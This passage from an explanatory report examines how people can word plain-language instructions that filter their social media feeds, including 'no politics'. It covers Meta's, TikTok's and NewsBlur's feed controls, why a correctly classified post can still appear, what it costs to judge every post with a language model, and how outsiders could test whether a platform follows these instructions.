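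The best-supported advice is to state which posts an instruction covers and which it doesn't. Explicit inclusions, exclusions and guidance for mixed cases improved agreement between people and most recent models, and all three models that Mamaev and colleagues tested largely followed the exception for strikes. Researchers wrote the definitions behind this evidence, but users' own instructions have the same gaps. The advice applies less well to feeds that run on small models, which may do worse with longer rules.

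A user who wants to change what the feed hides will gain more by changing what the instruction asks for than by polishing its style. Replacing words with synonyms made little difference in the one test that isolated this change, and Nakamura and colleagues found that techniques such as giving the model a role added little once the rules were clear.

Other advice is plausible but lacks a direct test on personal feeds:

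- Say whether a passing mention counts, since system prompts like Bonsai's leave this open.
- Put an exception next to the exclusion it limits, in case the system applies exclusions first.
- Use a separate sentence for each condition, so that the model is less likely to overlook one.
- After an edit, check some hidden posts as well as the visible ones, and don't read much into a change in one or two posts.

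Developers can do some of this work themselves. They could rephrase an exclusion as a positive question, which would plausibly improve the results. They could also run two wordings of the same instruction on a sample of posts and show the user a few on which the results differ. Nakamura and colleagues recommend a similar method, which uses disagreement between models to find gaps in written rules. Running two wordings doubles the number of model calls needed to judge the sample, but only while the user is setting up the filter.

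Following this advice, someone who began with "no politics, but keep climate science" might write: "Hide posts that are mainly about parties, elections, governments or legislation. Keep posts that only mention politics in passing. Keep posts about climate science even if they mention a government, but hide reports on climate bills." Another user could just as reasonably choose to keep reports on climate bills.

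## What feeds in public use show

Large platforms now accept written requests, but they decide how long a request lasts and how much weight it gets relative to what the software has inferred from the user's behaviour. On Threads, Meta's network for short text posts, the long instruction about parties, elections and climate bills would last a week at most. An unwanted post may therefore appear in one of these feeds even though the classifier sorted it correctly.

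### What people can ask for

In February 2026, Threads began letting users request changes to their feeds through a feature called Dear Algo. A user publishes a post such as "Dear Algo, show me more posts about podcasts". According to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, the feature runs alongside the existing recommendation software. Meta's examples were asking for more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a television series the user hasn't watched yet.

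On June 16, Threads added a private version, Your Algo. According to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*, the user asks for more or less of a topic and chooses whether the request lasts one, three or seven days. That suits someone avoiding spoilers, but someone who never wants to see politics would have to renew the request at least once a week.

Instagram's control, Your Algorithm, lists topics that the software has inferred from the user's activity, and the user can remove topics or add new ones. Meta launched it for Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026. Tapping a topic shows example videos, according to Social Media Today, so users can at least check what the label covers. Goodwin reports in *Instagram now lets users tell the algorithm what they want* that Instagram is also developing controls for people,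 moods and types of content. Those would cover some requests that Bonsai's users made but that a list of topics can't express.

Facebook's version, announced on October 13, 2026, is the closest of these to the research systems. Users can add or remove topics, or describe what they want in their own words. After someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Such a question might have helped the PILOT user whose dislike of a foreign language the system mistook for a dislike of art.

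Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, quotes Meta as saying that recommendations adapt to users' instructions "within the same session". But Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that Meta also says it combines these instructions with its existing signals, so they could change the feed quickly but only slightly.

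### Which controls remove posts

Meta's *User Control*, a list of its controls last updated in March 2026, makes it possible to compare written requests with the older settings.

| Control | What the user provides | What Meta says it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Words | words and emojis | hides suggested posts with those words in the caption or hashtags |
| Political content control | a single setting | determines whether Meta recommends political posts |
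| Snooze | a tap | stops suggested posts for 30 days |
| The X on a Facebook post | a tap | hides that post and reduces the number of similar ones |
| Your Algorithm and Dear Algo | preferred or disliked topics | shows more or less of a topic |

The controls closest to a hard exclusion don't accept a written sentence, and with the ones designed for stated preferences, the services promise only to show more or less of something. The list is older than Facebook's text box, but Meta also described the text box as a way to see more or less of something. So a written "no politics" on these services is best understood as a soft preference.

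Users who want to block a topic outright have to accept a cruder rule, such as a keyword filter. Meta's example for Hidden Words is a vegetarian who hides "meat", "steak" and "carnivore diet". If the filter matches those words wherever they occur, it will also hide recipes for cauliflower steak and meat-free lasagne, but it will miss a photograph of a sirloin captioned "dinner".

The political setting avoids that problem by covering a whole subject, but Meta defines the subject broadly, as posts "potentially related to" governments, elections or certain social issues. That could easily include climate science, and users can't write an exception to the setting. The setting also applies only to recommendations, so it doesn't affect election posts from a researcher whom a user follows for their papers.

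TikTok has a similar division. Its Manage Topics tool, launched in 2024, has a slider for each broad subject, such as sport or current affairs. Trattner notes that, according to TikTok, these controls don't eliminate a subject entirely. In 2025 the company added keyword filters that use AI to cover related words. Ammon News gives the example that filtering out "remodeling" also filters out "renovation". This should reduce missed exclusions, because the user no longer has to think of every synonym. It can also produce new wrongful removals, since the user didn't choose the additional words. For example, someone who filters out "remodeling" to avoid kitchen makeovers might miss a video they would have liked about the renovation of a cathedral.

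### Why a correctly sorted post can still appear

Facebook weighs a user's stated preference against the signals that already determine the ranking, including past engagement with similar content, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for marketers, notes that the October announcement gave no formula for how much the preference counts.

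A simple invented formula shows what can happen. Suppose a feed ranks each post by

(1 − w) × predicted engagement + w × fit with the instruction

where w is the weight of the instruction and both scores run from 0 to 1. The user has written "no politics". A minister's speech has a predicted engagement of 0.9, because the user tends to watch such clips to the end. The classifier correctly gives it a fit of 0. A gardening post has a predicted engagement of 0.4 and a fit of 1.

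With w at 0.2, the speech scores 0.72 and the gardening post 0.52, so the speech comes first. The order reverses only when w passes one third, and even then the speech stays in the feed, further down. The classifier has made no mistake. The system that Xu and colleagues tested at Meta can avoid this outcome because it removes posts that fit badly before it averages the scores.

The effect of an instruction can also fade. In November 2026 Meta's engineers explained that an interest the user adds gets extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). Earlier, when Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022, it said that "Show less" would "temporarily decrease" a post's ranking score, as quoted in Popular Science's *You can now tell Facebook to stop feeding you posts you hate*. Those buttons are now called "Interested"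 and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022).

When a request expires, the model can easily seem to have misclassified posts. Suppose a user asks once for less politics, and the request lasts seven days and keeps out 90% of political posts during that time. If political posts arrive at a steady rate, the request will have kept out only 21% of them after 30 days (0.9 × 7/30). A user who forgot the time limit would conclude that the model barely understood the request.

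A user's later behaviour may undo an instruction even if the instruction has no time limit. Trattner, who researches news recommendation, describes someone who reads about an illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the reader loses interest, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. If the reader removes the topic and later opens one related article, the software could treat that click as a sign of renewed interest. Trattner argues that an explicit removal should have a defined effect, and that if a system treats it as just another signal, the user can't be sure when the removal will stop working.

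Trattner also distinguishes three things a user could mean by "no politics": show the topic less often, hide it for a set period such as a month, or keep it out indefinitely. The wording doesn't show which one the user means, and a better classifier wouldn't resolve this. A feed could offer the three as choices when someone types an exclusion.

### The case for combining signals

Platforms have good reasons not to rely on written instructions alone. Few people write them, and an instruction covers only a small part of what the software has to decide. "No politics", for example, doesn't determine which of the thousands of other posts to show first. Meta (2022) described a similar problem with its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons. They produced far fewer examples to learn from than the billions produced by likes and other interactions, and engineers had to fit them into a system that already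 used thousands of signals.

Behaviour also helps with preferences that people can't or won't describe, such as the Bonsai participant's dislike of posts recommending a tool. A soft preference limits the harm from classification errors, since a post about school meals that is misclassified as politics moves down the feed instead of disappearing. This matters most for rare topics, where most of the posts a filter flags may be ones the user wants.

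There is strong evidence that people use behavioural feeds more than chronological ones. El Malki and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In experiments Meta ran in 2020, feeds closer to chronological order cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But these experiments compared ways of ranking and did not test written exclusions. Time spent is also a poor measure of whether people got what they wanted. El Malki and colleagues also cite studies in which engagement ranking showed users uncivil or emotional posts that they later said they didn't want.

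None of these reasons means that a platform has to weigh an exclusion against engagement. A feed can remove the posts that match an exclusion and then use every behavioural signal it has to rank the rest. Only the risk of misclassification favours moving posts down instead of removing them, and a platform could handle that by removing the matches the model identifies with high confidence and moving down only the doubtful ones. But a platform can reasonably read "less politics" as a request to weigh against other signals. Trattner would also let softer preferences adapt to behaviour, provided that their meaning is clear, but would keep an explicit pause or removal in force for as long as the platform said it would last.

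Platforms also have a commercial interest in feed controls. EMARKETER's *Instagram's Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* forecasts that average daily time on Instagram will stay at 17 minutes in 2026 and 2027, and suggests that the new controls could help raise it. A company that judges a control by how long users stay on the app might be satisfied with one that follows their exclusions only loosely.

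### The cost of judging every post

Cost is another reason large platforms don't have a language model read everything. NewsBlur, a service for following news sites and blogs, has a model read every new story. The model compares each story's title and text with users' descriptions of what they want to promote or hide, such as "sponsored content". NewsBlur's *Natural language text and image classifiers* puts the cost at roughly a tenth of a cent per story, or half a cent when the model examines the images.

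A social feed has many more candidate items than most people's news subscriptions. Suppose someone opens an app ten times a day, the system gathers 500 new candidates each time, and the person reads 200 posts a day in total. These post counts are invented, and the costs are based on NewsBlur's price for text.

| Method | Model calls per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every candidate against one exclusion | 5,000 | $5.00 |
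| Judge every candidate against three exclusions separately | 15,000 | $15.00 |
| Rank first, then judge only the top 250 posts | 250 | $0.25 |
| Interpret the instruction once, then match it to existing topic labels | 1, on days when the instruction changes | about $0.001 |

A large platform running its own small model would pay much less per call. But even at a hundredth of NewsBlur's price, the first method would cost 5 cents per user per day, or about $1.8 billion a year for 100 million users.

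Judging posts when a user opens the feed can also be slow. If each call takes half a second, judging 500 candidates one after another takes over four minutes. Running 100 calls at once reduces that to 2.5 seconds, which is still a long wait for a feed to open. NewsBlur avoids the wait by classifying stories as they arrive. El Malki and colleagues list cost, delay and safety among the reasons language models were not yet common as recommenders in large feeds.

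The third method takes much less computation because it skips posts the user would never have reached. The language model still reads each displayed post individually, and if a tenth of the top 250 posts are political, removing them leaves 225, enough for the day. Its weakness is that the 250 are chosen by ranking software that uses less computation than the model. If that software ranks political posts highly because the user tends to watch them, the filter could use most of its calls on posts it then removes.

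The last method is a common compromise, and PILOT works in roughly this way. A large model turns the instruction into topics or rules, and software that needs less computing power matches those with the posts. The platform labels each post once and can use the label in everyone's feed, so a post that is a candidate for 10,000 people needs one label instead of 10,000 separate judgements. The large model can also turn "no politics" into a rule to exclude the topic "politics", so the matching software doesn't have to process the negation, which embeddings handle badly.

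Instagram's topic list seems to rest on a similar idea. According to Goodwin, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that language models can now describe clusters of content in plain language, which gives people a clearer way to shape what the system infers they like. The user's choice then applies to a whole cluster, so its accuracy depends on which posts the software grouped together. If reports on climate bills share a cluster with research on melting ice, removing the cluster removes both. Even if the model correctly interprets "keep the science, lose the legislation", the matching step can't separate the two.

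A spending limit can also let through stories that a user's description would have hidden. NewsBlur users can set a monthly limit, and when they reach it, the service stops classifying new stories until the next billing period.

### Controls that might do very little

Introducing Instagram's wider controls, Mosseri wrote that as software gets better at prediction, "our sense of agency gets smaller" (post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*). A text box could restore that sense without changing many of the posts people see. El Malki and colleagues cite researchers who warn that showing people how a system works, without letting them act on it, can create a false sense of agency. A control that accepts requests but gives them little weight could do the same.

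Users can't easily tell whether a feed is following their instructions, because its content changes from hour to hour anyway. People who have just asked for less politics will probably credit their request for any drop in political posts. For example, if political posts make up 12% of a feed in the week before an election and 6% two weeks later, someone who typed "less politics" on election day would see the topic fall by half even if the platform had ignored the request.

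A comparison group solves this problem. The platform could randomly assign people to have their requests applied either at once or two weeks later. If political posts fall from 12% to 4% in the first group, and from 12% to 6% in the second while it is still waiting, applying the requests has reduced politics by a third, and the end of the election accounts for the rest of the drop. Trattner proposes similar tests to check whether "show less" lowers a topic's frequency against a suitable baseline and whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed time.

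Meta has published accuracy figures for the systems that Xu et al. and Guo et al. describe, but those figures don't measure how often people who exclude a topic on Facebook still see it, or which other posts the exclusion hides. NewsBlur's announcement gives no accuracy figure, though the service lets users test a description on a story before saving it and labels each matching story with the description it matched. These features help people find individual mistakes but don't measure how common mistakes are.

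According to Trattner's summary, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. A platform could meet both duties without measuring either kind of error. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend feedback with "swift, direct and lasting effects". A request that expires after seven days probably wouldn't meet that standard.

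### What an outside observer would need

Someone outside the company can partly test whether an instruction works by creating matched accounts. Suppose three accounts follow the same people and behave the same way, but only the third writes "no politics". Out of 1,000 posts each, the first two get 100 and 92 political posts, and the third gets 30. The first two differ by only 8, so chance is unlikely to explain the much larger drop in the third. The observer can conclude that the instruction works, and that about 3% of the posts shown to the third account are political posts the feed should have excluded.

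The same accounts provide only weak evidence of wrongful removals. The observer could list the non-political posts that appeared in the first two accounts' feeds but not the third's, but some of those would be missing by chance. The accounts also have no real owners who could supply personal labels. Volunteers could share their own feeds and label the posts, which would give a better count of missed exclusions, but their feeds wouldn't include the posts the platform had removed.

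To count both kinds of error, an observer would need a random sample of the posts that the instruction kept out. For a soft preference, the platform would first have to define "kept out", since it may not have deleted anything. A practical approach is to rank the same candidates twice, with and without the instruction, and count a post as kept out if the user would have reached it only in the ranking without the instruction. For someone who reads 200 posts, a post that the instruction moves from 5th place to 400th would count.

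The user would then label a mix of shown and withheld posts without knowing which were which, and the observer would weight the two groups by their true sizes. Without the weighting, the result can be as misleading as the recall figure for DiscomfortFilter was. The samples also need to be fairly large, because even if a user checks 300 of the posts shown and finds no politics, the true share of political posts could be as high as 1%.

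Labels alone are not enough to find the cause of an error. When a minister's speech appears in the feed of a user who wrote "no politics", the platform's records could reveal quite different faults.

| What the records show | Where the failure started |
|---|---|
| The request ran out the day before | The time limit |
| The system stored the request as "less about US elections" | The interpretation of the instruction |
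| The classifier labelled the speech "not political" | The judgement of the post |
| The classifier labelled it "political", but predicted engagement outweighed the label | The ranking |

Only the third row describes an error in sorting posts. A better classifier would do little to fix the other three problems, and an outside observer who saw only the finished feed couldn't tell any of the four apart.

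Such a test is easier to run on Bluesky, because outsiders can supply feeds there. The builder of a feed like Bonsai or PILOT has the instruction, the candidate posts and every sorting decision, and could ask users to label a sample of the hidden posts. The results would apply to that feed but couldn't show how much weight Facebook gives the same instruction.
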